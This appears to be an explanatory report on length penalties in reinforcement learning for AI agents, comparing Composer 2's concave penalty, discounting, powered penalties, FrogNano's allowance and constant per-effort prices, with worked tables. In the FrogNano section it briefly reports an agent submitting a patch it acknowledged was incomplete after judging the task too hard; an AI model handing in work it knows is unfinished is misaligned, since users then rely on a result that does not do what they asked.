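# Nonlinear length penalties in reinforcement learning for AI agents

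## What is a length penalty, and why are agents trained with one?

A length penalty reduces an AI system's reward during training by an amount that grows with how much the system wrote or did. The agents in this report are large language models that work on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a file reader or a command line and reading the output. Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes higher-scoring behavior more likely. When the score depends only on success, agents often learn to do more work than a task needs, so developers add a length penalty to discourage the extra work.

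The simplest length penalty lowers the reward by the same amount for every extra step. With a nonlinear penalty, that amount changes as the attempt gets longer. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained its coding model Composer 2 with a penalty in which each extra step lowers the reward by less than the one before. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the aim was for the model to solve easy requests quickly and think longer on hard ones.

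### What a run consists of

A run, also called a rollout or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of tools. If the model outputs a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user without calling another tool.

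Suppose a developer reports that a function called `average` crashes on an empty list. The model produces thinking tokens, which are working text that precedes an action (a token is a word or a fragment of one). It then calls a search tool, and the tool output gives a file and a line number. Its second call opens the file, where the code divides by the length of the list. A third call edits the file so that an empty list returns zero. This edit, called the patch, is what the developer wanted. A fourth call runs the project's tests, which pass, and the model writes a final message describing the change.

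That run had four tool calls and five turns. Here, as in most training papers, a turn is one round of model output together with any tool response, though Bolin uses the word for the entire trip from request to final message. The agent could also have looked up every other place that calls `average`, or written a new test for the empty case. Whether that extra work would be useful or a waste of the developer's time depends on the project.

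"Length" can mean several things. Composer 2's penalty uses a weighted mix of thinking tokens, tool-call tokens, tool-output tokens, final-message tokens, tool calls and turns. The choice of what to count matters for cost because each new query includes the whole history of the run. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured eight models on coding tasks and found that this re-read input added more to the bill than the text the models wrote.

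### How training scores a run

Much of this training uses tasks whose outcome a program can check. The program gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for an incorrect one, using a symbolic checker for mathematics and a compiler or tests for code (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). For a coding agent, the tests usually check only the final state of the files.

The training procedure then samples a group of several runs on the same task, scores each one, and subtracts the group's average score to get each run's advantage. Training makes the behavior in a run more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Here is an invented group of four runs, first with success as the only reward and then with a penalty of 0.005 per step.

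| Run | Steps | Solved? | Reward | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | yes | 1 | +0.50 | 0.94 | +0.59 |
| B | 20 | no | 0 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.45 |
| C | 40 | yes | 1 | +0.50 | 0.80 | +0.45 |
| D | 48 | no | 0 | −0.50 | −0.24 | −0.59 |

The solve rate, meaning the share of runs that succeed, is 50% here. Without the penalty, runs A and C get the same push although C took more than three times as many steps. With the penalty the average falls from 0.50 to 0.35, and A comes out ahead of C. Both successes still stand well above both failures, because the charge is small next to the reward for solving the task. (This example charges failed runs too, which some developers avoid.)

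Training recipes differ in how they calculate the advantage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses groups of 16 answers and divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Cursor omits that division because it magnifies trivial differences in groups where every run is equally correct. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares each run with the average of the other runs in its group.

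Two properties of the basic scheme affect run length. First, every step in a run shares the run's advantage, so a pointless search in a successful run is reinforced as much as the edit that fixed the bug. Cui and colleagues designed their method to address this weakness. Second, when all runs in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) explains this for groups in which nearly all runs fail, and the same arithmetic applies when all succeed. So if the agent always solves a task, a success-only reward doesn't favor solving it in 12 steps over 40.

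### Why runs tend to get longer

If one more round of checking saves one run in twenty from failure and doesn't change the outcome of the other nineteen, runs with the extra check succeed slightly more often. They therefore get slightly higher advantages on average, and training makes the check more common. The reward doesn't penalize the nineteen wasted checks. The extra checking can then spread to easy tasks, where the reward doesn't discourage it either.

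DeepSeek-R1 made this growth famous in January 2025. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its average response grew steadily longer, with more checking and more attempts at alternative approaches. At the time, responses seemed to be growing because longer reasoning produced better answers, and on hard mathematics the extra length probably did help.

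Agents have shown the same pattern. As the coding agent in *SWE-Master* (2026) was trained, its number of turns rose gradually along with its reward. *Libra* (2026), which describes a system for allocating hardware during agent training, reports that the average sequence grew from about 2,500 to 11,500 tokens.

Responses tend to get longer during training, but there are exceptions. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows median response length falling during training for two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. Jayadas and colleagues trained a much smaller model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with no length term in the reward. In their longest run with partial credit for near-miss answers, searches per question fell from 6.6 to 3.4 and tokens from 6,435 to 3,694. They argue that a hard cap of 8,192 tokens acted as a hidden penalty, because a run that hit the cap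 never delivered an answer and scored zero. The evidence for this is correlational, but it fits the account above, in which length grows when nothing penalizes extra work.

### What long runs cost

Long runs make users wait longer and pay more, even when the run fails. Bai and colleagues found that agentic coding used on the order of a thousand times as many tokens as ordinary chat about code or single-round code reasoning. When the same model ran the same task four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases runs differed by a factor of 30.

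Long runs raise the developer's training costs. In the measurements of *ROSE* (2026), generating runs took over 70% of total training time, and a few very long runs account for much of that. In Libra's measurements on a set of coding tasks, the longest 10% of runs took up more than half of the generation time. Lengthening sequences from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens multiplied generation time by 95 but the time for the training computation by only 3.9. Other processors sit idle while long runs finish, for up to 30% of processor hours according to *TIDE* (2026). In an example from *Pacemaker* (2026), one slow run held up the seven finished runs in its group because the group's average requires all eight scores.

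Failed runs also use resources, and *SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) measured how much. It paired each of five scaffolds (the programs that supply the tools and run the loop) with three language models, and ran the 15 combinations on 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real bug reports with tests. Two of the scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, let the model choose its next action; the other three follow a more or less fixed procedure. For each combination, the paper compared average resource use on solved and unsolved issues. The following rows show the range.

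| Scaffold and model | Solve rate | Tokens, failed | Tokens, solved | Seconds, failed | Seconds, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 8,867,000 | 1,865,000 | 658 | 167 |
| OpenHands, Llama-3.3-70B | 20% | 1,068,000 | 238,000 | 239 | 79 |
| AutoCodeRover, Llama-3.3-70B | 28% | 540,000 | 147,000 | 123 | 46 |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3-32B | 28% | 519,000 | 383,000 | 275 | 178 |
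| Agentless, GPT-4o-mini | 26% | 58,000 | 54,000 | 998 | 1,121 |

In the first row, 45 of the 50 attempts failed, and they used about 98% of all tokens. Fan and colleagues attribute the pattern to agents' inability to recognize when continuing is futile, so a stuck agent repeats itself until it hits an external limit, which for SWE-agent was one dollar per issue. Agentless follows a fixed procedure that leaves less room for this, and its failed runs were slightly faster than its successful ones. The models are old now and the samples are small (the first row's solved average rests on five issues), but the gap has appeared in later work. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of tool-use setups on one software task, the median failed run consumed 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run 81,510.

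Long runs are not necessarily bad runs. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analyzes 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But hard tasks produce both longer runs and more failures. Among runs on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed ones. This comparison is between different agents, though, so successful runs may be longer because better agents are more thorough.

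The best comparison would hold both the task and the agent fixed, and Bai and colleagues come closest to it by running each model four times on each task. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off. The expensive runs contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, so it seems that some extra work improves accuracy but a good deal of it doesn't. Agents also use compute on tasks they fail to solve. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, 12.4% of the compute went to the 55 tasks that no agent solved.

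### The trade-off, and three shapes of penalty

An agent under too little pressure to be brief does unnecessary work on easy tasks. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) surveys this problem in models that reason without tools, which write long, redundant reasoning even for trivial questions. Too much pressure makes the agent do shallow work on hard tasks, and it may drop valuable steps. Among Mehtiyev and Assunção's 19 agents, those that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent more of their steps on testing (0.50). *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports a test in which a penalty applied throughout training cut an agent's median number of turns from 10 to 7, while one of its success measures fell from 62.3% to 59.1%.

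Many current models let users control how much work the model puts in by choosing an effort level, such as medium or high. But users have to guess how hard the task will be for the model, and they guess poorly. Bai and colleagues found only a modest link between human difficulty ratings and the tokens agents used, and the models systematically underestimated their own token use. This is much of the appeal of building the adjustment into training.

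A common way to write the reward, given in *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is

reward = correctness − α · f(length),

where α sets the overall strength of the penalty and f sets its shape. The useful quantity for describing the shape is the marginal price, which is how much the penalty rises when the run grows by one more unit of length. All three shapes below charge more for a longer run.

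- A **linear** penalty has the same marginal price at every length.
- A **concave** penalty has a marginal price that falls as the run grows.
- A **convex** penalty has a marginal price that rises as the run grows.

The table gives one invented example of each, scaled so that all three penalties are 0.20 for a run of 100 steps. A successful run receives a reward of 1 before the penalty.

| Penalty for a run of x steps | 25 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
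|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 0.002 · x | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Concave: 0.02 · √x | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Convex: 0.00002 · x² | 0.0125 | 0.20 | 3.20 |

Run length quadruples from each column to the next, so the linear penalty also quadruples, while the concave penalty doubles and the convex penalty grows sixteenfold. At 100 steps the three penalties are equal, but one more step adds about 0.002 to the linear penalty, 0.001 to the concave one and 0.004 to the convex one. At 400 steps, one more step adds about 0.002, 0.0005 and 0.016, respectively.

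Developers can use linear, convex or concave penalties. Linear penalties are common. A penalty that grows exponentially with length is convex, and Composer 2's penalty is concave. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a coding agent with 4 billion parameters, uses a mixed form: a successful run of n tokens has no penalty if n is at most N, and a penalty of α · ln(n/N) if n is larger. The penalty for each additional token is zero up to N, jumps to α/N there, and then falls as α/n, so the penalty is concave only beyond N.

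## How does a penalty with a falling price work?

Cursor calculates Composer 2's length penalty in two stages. It first reduces a run to a single length x, the weighted mix of tokens, tool calls and turns from the previous section. A formula in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* then turns x into a penalty:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The constants k and q, which Cursor chooses, set how the curve bends.

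### From the formula to the price

The marginal price is the slope of this curve. Differentiating (1 + kx)^(1−q) gives k(1 − q)(1 + kx)^(−q). The factor k(1 − q) cancels with the denominator, which leaves

marginal price = (1 + kx)^(−q).

The price is 1 at x = 0, whatever k and q are, and it falls as x grows if both are positive. A larger k makes it fall sooner, because the price reaches 2^(−q) at x = 1/k (about 0.71 when q is 0.5). A larger q makes it fall faster. When a run is already long, each doubling of its length divides the price by roughly 2^q.

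Some values of q give familiar curves.

- At q = 0 the price stays at 1 and C(x) = x, so the penalty is linear.
- As q approaches 1, C(x) approaches ln(1 + kx)/k. The penalty is then logarithmic and keeps growing, but very slowly. (Putting q = 1 directly into the formula gives zero divided by zero, hence the limit.)
- When q is above 1, the penalty has a ceiling of 1/(k(q − 1)). Near the ceiling, extra work is almost free.

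The next table gives the penalty for four lengths with k = 1.

| Length x | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q near 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 2.20 | 0.89 |
| 99 | 99 | 18 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 120 | 120 | 20 | 4.80 | 0.99 |

At q = 0.5 the formula simplifies to 2(√(1 + x) − 1). Increasing x from 3 to 8 adds 2 to the penalty, and so does increasing it from 99 to 120. Five extra units early in a run therefore add as much to the penalty as 21 late in the run.

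These values are only illustrative, because Cursor published neither its constants nor the weights in x. With k = 0.01 instead of 1, and q still at 0.5, the same five early units add 4.9 to the penalty and the 21 late ones add 14.5, which is much closer to a linear penalty. So the formula shows the kind of curve Cursor used, but not how strongly it bends over the lengths of real runs.

Suppose the reward for a successful run is 1 − 0.02 · C(x), with k = 1 and q = 0.5. Two successful runs on an easy task have lengths 3 and 8, so their rewards are 0.96 and 0.92. Two successful runs on a hard task have lengths 99 and 120, so their rewards are 0.64 and 0.60. Training compares runs on the same task, so it favors the shorter run by 0.04 on both tasks. A linear penalty that produced the same 0.04 gap on the easy task would produce a gap of 0.168 on the hard one.

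At q = 0.5, the concave penalty adds less for each extra step as a run gets longer, but the agent still gains more from halving a long run than from halving a short one. Halving a run from 120 steps to 60 reduces the penalty by 6.4 units, while halving one from 8 to 4 reduces it by 1.5.

### Erratic lengths cost less than steady ones

For the same average run length, a concave penalty is lower on average when an agent's run length varies than when it is constant. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty is 0 for a length of 0, 4 for a length of 8 and 8 for a length of 24. (No real run has length 0, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) An agent whose runs have length 0 half the time and 24 the other half has an average penalty of 4, the same as an agent whose runs always have length 8, although its average length is 12. If its runs always had length 12, its average penalty would be 5.2.

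The same thing happens with more realistic lengths. An even mix of lengths 3 and 120 averages 61.5 units and has an average penalty of 11, while a constant length of 61.5 has a penalty of 13.8. In general, a concave penalty is lower on average for varying lengths than for a constant length with the same average. A convex penalty is higher for varying lengths, and a linear penalty is the same for both.

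The user's bill and waiting time depend on a run's actual length, so two agents with equal average penalties can differ considerably in what they cost to run. Within any one group, long runs still get lower rewards than equally successful short ones, so the penalty doesn't encourage needlessly long runs. But it penalizes an agent comparatively lightly for trying a quick fix and starting a long investigation only if that fails. Some users would prefer that agent, while others would prefer predictable run times. Bai and colleagues found that repeated runs of one model on one task already differ about twofold in cost on average. Cursor has not reported whether its penalty widened or narrowed that spread.

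### Cursor's reason and its results

Cursor reduces the penalty for each additional unit of work as a run gets longer because of how extra work feels to the user. On an easy task that takes a few tool calls, the user notices any additional effort. On a task that might take hundreds of calls, the user hardly notices a few more. This is a plausible account of how users experience waiting, but the money spent on a token doesn't depend on when in the run the agent writes it. The case for a constant penalty per token starts from that fact.

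The formula doesn't measure difficulty, so an agent that has wandered for 100 units on an easy task faces the same low marginal penalty as one that needed those 100 units for a hard task. The scheme works to the extent that hard tasks produce longer runs. Cursor relied on the same assumption elsewhere in training. In later stages, it showed the model harder tasks more often, judging difficulty by simple signs such as the number of turns and thinking tokens. With a concave penalty, this shift toward longer runs also lowers the typical marginal penalty.

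The aim of matching effort to difficulty is older than Composer 2: Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes it for the previous model.

Cursor reports that its length penalties led the model to learn efficient habits, such as making several tool calls in parallel. To see how the penalty could encourage this, suppose x were just the number of tool calls plus the number of turns. Reading three files in three separate turns would add 6 to x, and reading them all in one turn would add 4. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the parallel version reduces the penalty by 0.82 at the start of a run but by only 0.20 after the run has reached length 99, so the incentive is about four times stronger early on. These habits can't be attributed to the curved penalty alone, because Cursor had already given the first Composer model incentives to use tools efficiently and maximize parallelism.

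Composer 2 scored well, as the table shows in percentages of tasks solved, measured in Cursor's own setup. CursorBench uses tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers, SWE-bench Multilingual uses bug reports in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench uses command-line tasks. Kimi K2.5 is the open model Cursor started from.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 1 | Composer 1.5 | Composer 2 |
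|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 38.0 | 44.2 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 56.9 | 65.9 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 40.0 | 47.9 | 61.7 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 63.9 on CursorBench.

The scores are weak evidence of the penalty's effect, because Cursor published no run without it. The gains could also come from Composer 2's additional pretraining on code, its large amount of reinforcement learning, or its other rewards for coding style, communication and tool use. Cursor sometimes added rewards when it noticed odd habits, such as long reasoning written into code comments.

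Composer 2's runs weren't unusually short either, using about as many tokens on CursorBench as those of other models. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, emphasizes that the model costs significantly less to run than comparable models, but cost per task also depends on model size, and Composer 2 uses only 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for any one token. The model might have written far more without the penalty. The penalty may also have shortened easy runs and left hard ones alone, which an overall comparison of tokens could hide. Cursor's published results aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

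*Introducing Composer 2.5* lists "effort calibration" among the behaviors Cursor improved in the successor model, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes a reward for brevity alongside a reward for success.

### Discounting, an older falling price

Long before language models, researchers in reinforcement learning used discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each step before the reward arrives. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to models that solve mathematics problems. Their reward is

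reward = γ^K · correctness + formatting reward,

where K is the number of reasoning tokens. A wrong answer earns nothing for correctness at any length, so the length charge applies only to correct answers.

Discounting penalizes a correct answer by 1 − γ^K, and one more token adds (1 − γ)γ^K to the penalty. This increment shrinks as K grows, so the penalty is concave, and it never exceeds 1. If γ is 0.999, the first 100 tokens add 0.095, while the 100 tokens after the thousandth add 0.035. Cursor's formula includes this curve as a limiting case, because (1 + kx)^(−q) approaches an exponential decay as q grows with kq fixed.

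When γ is very close to 1, the price barely falls over the length of an answer, and discounting acts like a constant charge of 1 − γ per token. Ayoub and colleagues analyze this regime. They write the expected reward of a policy (a particular way for the model to behave) as approximately

success rate · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)),

where L is the average length of its successful answers. From this they prove that, for a finite set of policies and γ close enough to 1, the best policy has the highest success rate available and, among the policies that tie on success, the shortest successful answers.

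How close γ must be to 1 depends on the problem and the model. Suppose one policy solves 90% of problems in 500 tokens and another solves 85% in 200 tokens. The more accurate policy gets the higher discounted reward only if γ is above about 0.9998. Ayoub and colleagues recommend lowering γ until accuracy in training begins to drop.

In experiments on GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, discounting cut the average response of Qwen2.5 7B from 218 to 170 tokens (22%) and that of Llama 3 8B from 125 to 109 (13%), with essentially unchanged accuracy. On the harder MATH problems, both models' responses became about 22% shorter, and accuracy again moved by less than half a point. This is less surprising than it sounds because the chosen γ was the one that gave the shortest answers among the discounted settings whose training accuracy matched or exceeded that of the undiscounted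 run. The results therefore show that such a setting existed for each model, and finding it took several training runs.

In a sweep with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, stronger discounting (a lower γ) reliably shortened answers but could reduce accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues also warn that a model that changes too quickly under discounting can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason, so they limit how much it can change in each stretch of training. When they discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 point because the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.

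Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a research agent trained with discounted rewards. The agent searches the web and runs code, averaging 23 reasoning steps per task. In a correct run of T steps, step i receives r · γ^(T−i), where r is the reward for the outcome. The last step receives the full reward, and earlier steps receive less the further they are from the end. If γ were 0.95, an illustrative value, the first step would receive 0.63r in a 10-step run and 0.38r in a 20-step run. Training therefore reinforces the opening moves of short successful runs more than those of long ones. In Composer 2's scheme, by contrast, the length penalty changes a single reward for the whole run. Moonshot AI published no comparison with an agent trained without discounting.

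### The powered length penalty

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, proposed a penalty in June 2025 with much the same purpose as Composer 2's, for models that write a single answer and call no tools. Their "powered length penalty" gives a wrong answer a reward of 0 and a correct answer a reward of

1 + α/length^γ,

where γ is now an exponent and α sets the strength. The length term is a bonus that shrinks as the answer grows, which has the same effect as a penalty because training looks only at differences within a group.

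With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, a correct answer of 300 tokens earns 1.231 and one of 600 tokens earns 1.163, a difference of 0.068. The reward falls by only 0.008 between 7,000 and 10,000 tokens. So on a problem that needs thousands of tokens, nearly all of the training signal comes from whether the answer is right.

Ling and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Arora and Zanette, which rescales lengths within each group before penalizing them. After rescaling, the difference between 7,000 and 10,000 tokens has as much effect as the difference between 300 and 600. Dividing rewards by the group's spread causes a similar problem, and Ling and colleagues abandoned a training algorithm that does so. They add a bonus to 1 instead of subtracting a penalty from it so that a correct answer always earns more than 1, however large α is. A strong enough subtraction can push the reward for a long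 correct answer down toward that of a wrong one.

Training used 3,200 GSM8K questions. The test sets were GSM8K, MATH500 (500 harder problems) and the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with α = 4.

| Test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,629 | 218 | 92.6% | 90.1% |
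| MATH500 | 4,141 | 1,906 | 92.4% | 91.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,816 | 9,056 | 54.7% | 55.7% |

Answers became 87% shorter on GSM8K, the easiest test, 54% shorter on MATH500 and 29% shorter on AIME, the hardest. The model also stopped using its separate thinking section where it didn't need it. The section appeared in 26 of 1,319 answers on GSM8K, 162 of 500 on MATH500 and all 30 on AIME. This pattern is close to what Ling and colleagues wanted, and it is more informative than the one-point gain on AIME, which is too small to mean much with 30 problems.

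It is less clear that the shape of the penalty produced the pattern. Training answers were limited to 2,000 tokens, so the model never trained on answers of 7,000 to 10,000 tokens, where each extra token adds almost nothing to the penalty. Its behavior on AIME must have carried over from training on easy problems. The limit also favored short answers, since any answer that exceeded it scored zero, and the original model averaged 1,629 tokens on these problems. The "before" columns describe the original model, not one given the same training without a length term, so comparing against them combines the effect of the penalty with the effect of reinforcement learning in general.

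The headline results for a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, use α = 5 on GSM8K and AIME but α = 2 on MATH500. With α = 2 on all three tests, answers still became shorter and accuracy still rose, from 76.5% to 86.2% on GSM8K, from 82.9% to 85.1% on MATH500 and from 27.7% to 33.3% on AIME. With α = 5, accuracy on MATH500 was 81.9%, slightly below the original model's.

The flattening curve also did not protect hard problems from an excessive penalty. When Ling and colleagues raised α to 10 for the larger model, accuracy fell by 5 points on GSM8K, 13.5 on MATH500 and 12.4 on AIME.

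### FrogNano's free allowance

Microsoft released FrogNano in September 2026, and its developers published much more than Cursor did about how the penalty fitted into training. They trained the model in five iterations. Each iteration added about 300 synthetic tasks, which they adjusted so that the current model could solve each task in some attempts but not all. For every training update, the model made eight attempts at each of 32 tasks.

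The *FrogNano* report gives these rewards, where n is the number of tokens that the model wrote and N is the free allowance.

| Outcome of the run | Reward |
|---|---|
| Solved and finished, n at most N | 1 |
| Solved and finished, n above N | 1 − α · ln(n/N) |
| Solved, but the run hit a limit before finishing | 0.5 |
| Not solved | 0 |

The count n includes reasoning, messages and tool calls, but not tool output or the number of turns. Above the allowance N, each doubling of n adds the same amount, α · ln 2, to the penalty. The penalty is the logarithmic case of Cursor's formula, applied to the tokens beyond N with k = 1/N and rescaled. Microsoft gives no values for α or N.

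The penalty has a success gate, meaning that it applies only to runs that solved the task. A failed run gets a reward of 0 regardless of length, so the agent has no direct incentive to fail quickly and gets no extra penalty for long, unsuccessful exploration. Runs get the half reward if their code passes the tests but they reached the limit on context, tokens per turn, turns or time. This gives the agent some credit for a correct solution, but normally less than it would get for finishing on its own.

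Before subtracting any penalty, the developers also discarded groups in which all eight runs had the same reward. If all eight runs solve a task, their penalized rewards can still differ because their lengths differ. Checking after the penalty would keep such a group, and the agent would learn from it only to be shorter. Because the developers checked first, the penalty never acts on tasks the agent solves every time, which are the tasks where overwork is easiest to recognize. This probably made little practical difference for FrogNano, because its developers had chosen tasks of medium difficulty and discarded very few groups.

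The penalty took effect at iteration 3. Reasoning had been getting longer from one iteration to the next, which slowed training, and models with very long runs proved harder to improve further. The table gives measurements of the model from a later re-evaluation on SWE-bench Verified. The last column shows the share of tool-using steps in which the model made more than one tool call.

| Iteration | Solve rate | Tokens written | Steps | Steps with several calls |
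|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.4% | 11,000 | 37.8 | – |
| 1 | 48.2% | 12,000 | 20.1 | 32.28% |
| 2 | 53.4% | 16,300 | 30.2 | 41.48% |
| 3 (penalty begins) | 58.3% | 13,200 | 33.7 | 0.16% |
| 4 | 58.6% | 14,700 | 43.4 | 0.46% |
| 5 | 61.6% | 19,300 | 62.9 | 1.79% |

At iteration 3, the model wrote 19% fewer tokens than before, and its solve rate rose by nearly five percentage points. Each iteration also added new training tasks, so the table alone can't isolate the penalty's effect. The developers also trained with and without the penalty, a comparison Cursor did not report making. Average tokens grew faster without the penalty, and the developers report that it did not noticeably reduce performance. They support this with a plot of tokens but give no solve rates for the version without the penalty, so a small loss of accuracy remains possible.

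Length began to rise again after iteration 3, even with the penalty in place. By iteration 5 the model was writing more than it had before the penalty began. The developers had made the tasks harder for that iteration and doubled the limits on context and turns, so at least part of the growth may have come from harder tasks requiring longer work. A logarithmic penalty leaves room for this because each additional unit of length adds less to the penalty than the one before.

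The failure analysis is somewhat reassuring about giving up early, since the developers attributed only 7% of the finished model's failed runs to premature termination and 90.8% to gaps in reasoning. Most often the agent pursued the wrong cause or misread the specification. In the rarest group, failures from about step 80 onward, the agent understood the task and found the right files but submitted a patch it had acknowledged was incomplete, often after deciding that the task was too hard. This looks like giving up, but the report has no matching analysis of a model trained without the penalty. Over the whole of training, the share of runs in which the agent tested its work rose from 53.4% in the base model to 94.3% after iteration 5.

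Parallel tool calls, however, were common in the first two iterations and almost disappeared at iteration 3. The finished model's rate is 1.71% in the report's main text, slightly below the figure in the table. In contrast, Composer 2's penalty counts turns as well as tokens, and its developers reported more parallel calling. A penalty on tokens alone gives the agent little reason to combine calls or to separate them, since three calls take about as many tokens in one turn as in three, so it doesn't explain such a sharp fall. The cause is unknown, because iteration 3 introduced new tasks along with the penalty, and the comparison without the penalty covers tokens but not parallel calls.

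The loss of parallel calls did make runs take more steps. In a separate experiment, the developers trained the finished model further on successful runs from iteration 2 that included many parallel calls. The rate of parallel calls rose to 17.7%, and the average run fell from 53.5 steps to 36.6 (the starting figure is lower than the re-evaluation's 62.9). The solve rate on SWE-bench Verified was 59.6%, about two points below FrogNano's 61.5%.

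## Does a falling price buy more useful depth than a constant one?

Compared with a constant price, a falling price encourages an agent to work longer on long tasks relative to short ones. If the developer wants to solve as many tasks as possible for a given total cost, a constant price does better in theory. A falling price makes more sense if users mind delay less once a run is long, or if they value hard tasks more than easy ones.

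Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, chose a length penalty that grows at a constant rate for its coding model SWE-2. It released SWE-2 in September 2026, six months after Composer 2.

### One constant price per effort level

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the reward for a run at effort level e as

R = S − λ_e · C,

where S is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, C is the run's cost, and λ_e is the price of one unit of cost at that effort level. The price differs between levels but stays the same throughout a run, and a single training run covers all the levels. Kimi K3, the open model that Cognition started from, came out of a more elaborate procedure with separate expert models and a token budget for each problem.

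Cognition set each λ to the local slope of K3's curve of success against cost. To see why, suppose a base model has three effort levels with the invented costs and solve rates below. Around medium effort, raising the cost from $1 to $4 increases the solve rate by 10 percentage points, so the slope is about 0.033 per dollar.

| Effort level | Cost per run | Solve rate | Average reward, λ = 0.033 | Average reward, λ = 0.08 |
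|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $1 | 40% | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Medium | $2 | 46% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| High | $4 | 50% | 0.37 | 0.18 |

With λ at 0.033, medium effort has the best average reward of the three. Training at medium effort therefore does little to push the model toward low or high effort, and the model raises its reward mainly by solving more tasks at the same cost or the same tasks at a lower cost. With λ at 0.08, low effort has the best reward, so training would pull the medium setting down toward it. Cognition said it aimed to improve the whole curve while preserving its shape.

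*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a similar scheme. DeepSeek puts an effort level between 1 and 100 in the model's instructions and subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the number of reasoning tokens. The penalty per token falls exponentially as the effort level rises. During training, DeepSeek compares each run only with others on the same task at the same effort level.

The deduction also has a maximum, and once a run reaches it, further tokens add no penalty. DeepSeek's scheme is therefore linear only for runs below the maximum and concave overall, because the deduction per token is constant and then drops to zero. How much this matters depends on how often runs reach the maximum.

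### When it pays to stop

Let p(x) be the probability that an agent has solved a task after x units of work. One more unit raises the expected reward by the increase in p and lowers it by the marginal price, so the agent should keep working while the increase is larger than the marginal price and stop when the two are equal. DeepSeek states this rule for its own penalty in an appendix.

The rule is to stop when the gain from one more step equals the penalty for it. With a constant penalty per step, this works if each step helps less than the one before. If the penalty per step falls as the run gets longer, the gain has to shrink faster than the penalty does. Otherwise the point where they are equal can be the worst place to stop, and the agent does better by quitting at once or continuing much longer. Agents don't calculate this, but training pushes them toward the rule because runs that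 stop too early or too late get lower rewards on average.

DeepSeek uses the rule to explain its exponential schedule. If the gain from further reasoning also shrinks exponentially, equal increases in effort level produce equal increases in length. For example, if the gain falls to 37% of its value every 2,000 tokens and the per-token penalty does the same every 25 effort points, raising the effort level by 25 adds 2,000 tokens. DeepSeek presents this as a local approximation because the effort instruction can also change the model's strategy directly.

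A constant price doesn't impose a constant length, because a model can keep going wherever further reasoning still helps. At effort 25, DeepSeek's model wrote an average of 4,600 tokens per response on AIME 2026 and 29,100 on MathArena Apex 2025, a much harder set of competition problems. At effort 100, the averages were 11,400 and 86,100. The model wrote six to eight times as much on the harder problems at the same effort level, though the maximum deduction and habits from earlier training may also have contributed to this difference. The extra effort also raised accuracy much more on the harder set, from 25.3% to 65.6%, than on GPQA Diamond, a science test where it rose by 1.3 points.

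Results were less consistent for coding agents. A higher effort level always produced more tokens across three scaffolds and two tests, but in most of the six combinations, success plateaued or dipped at intermediate settings.

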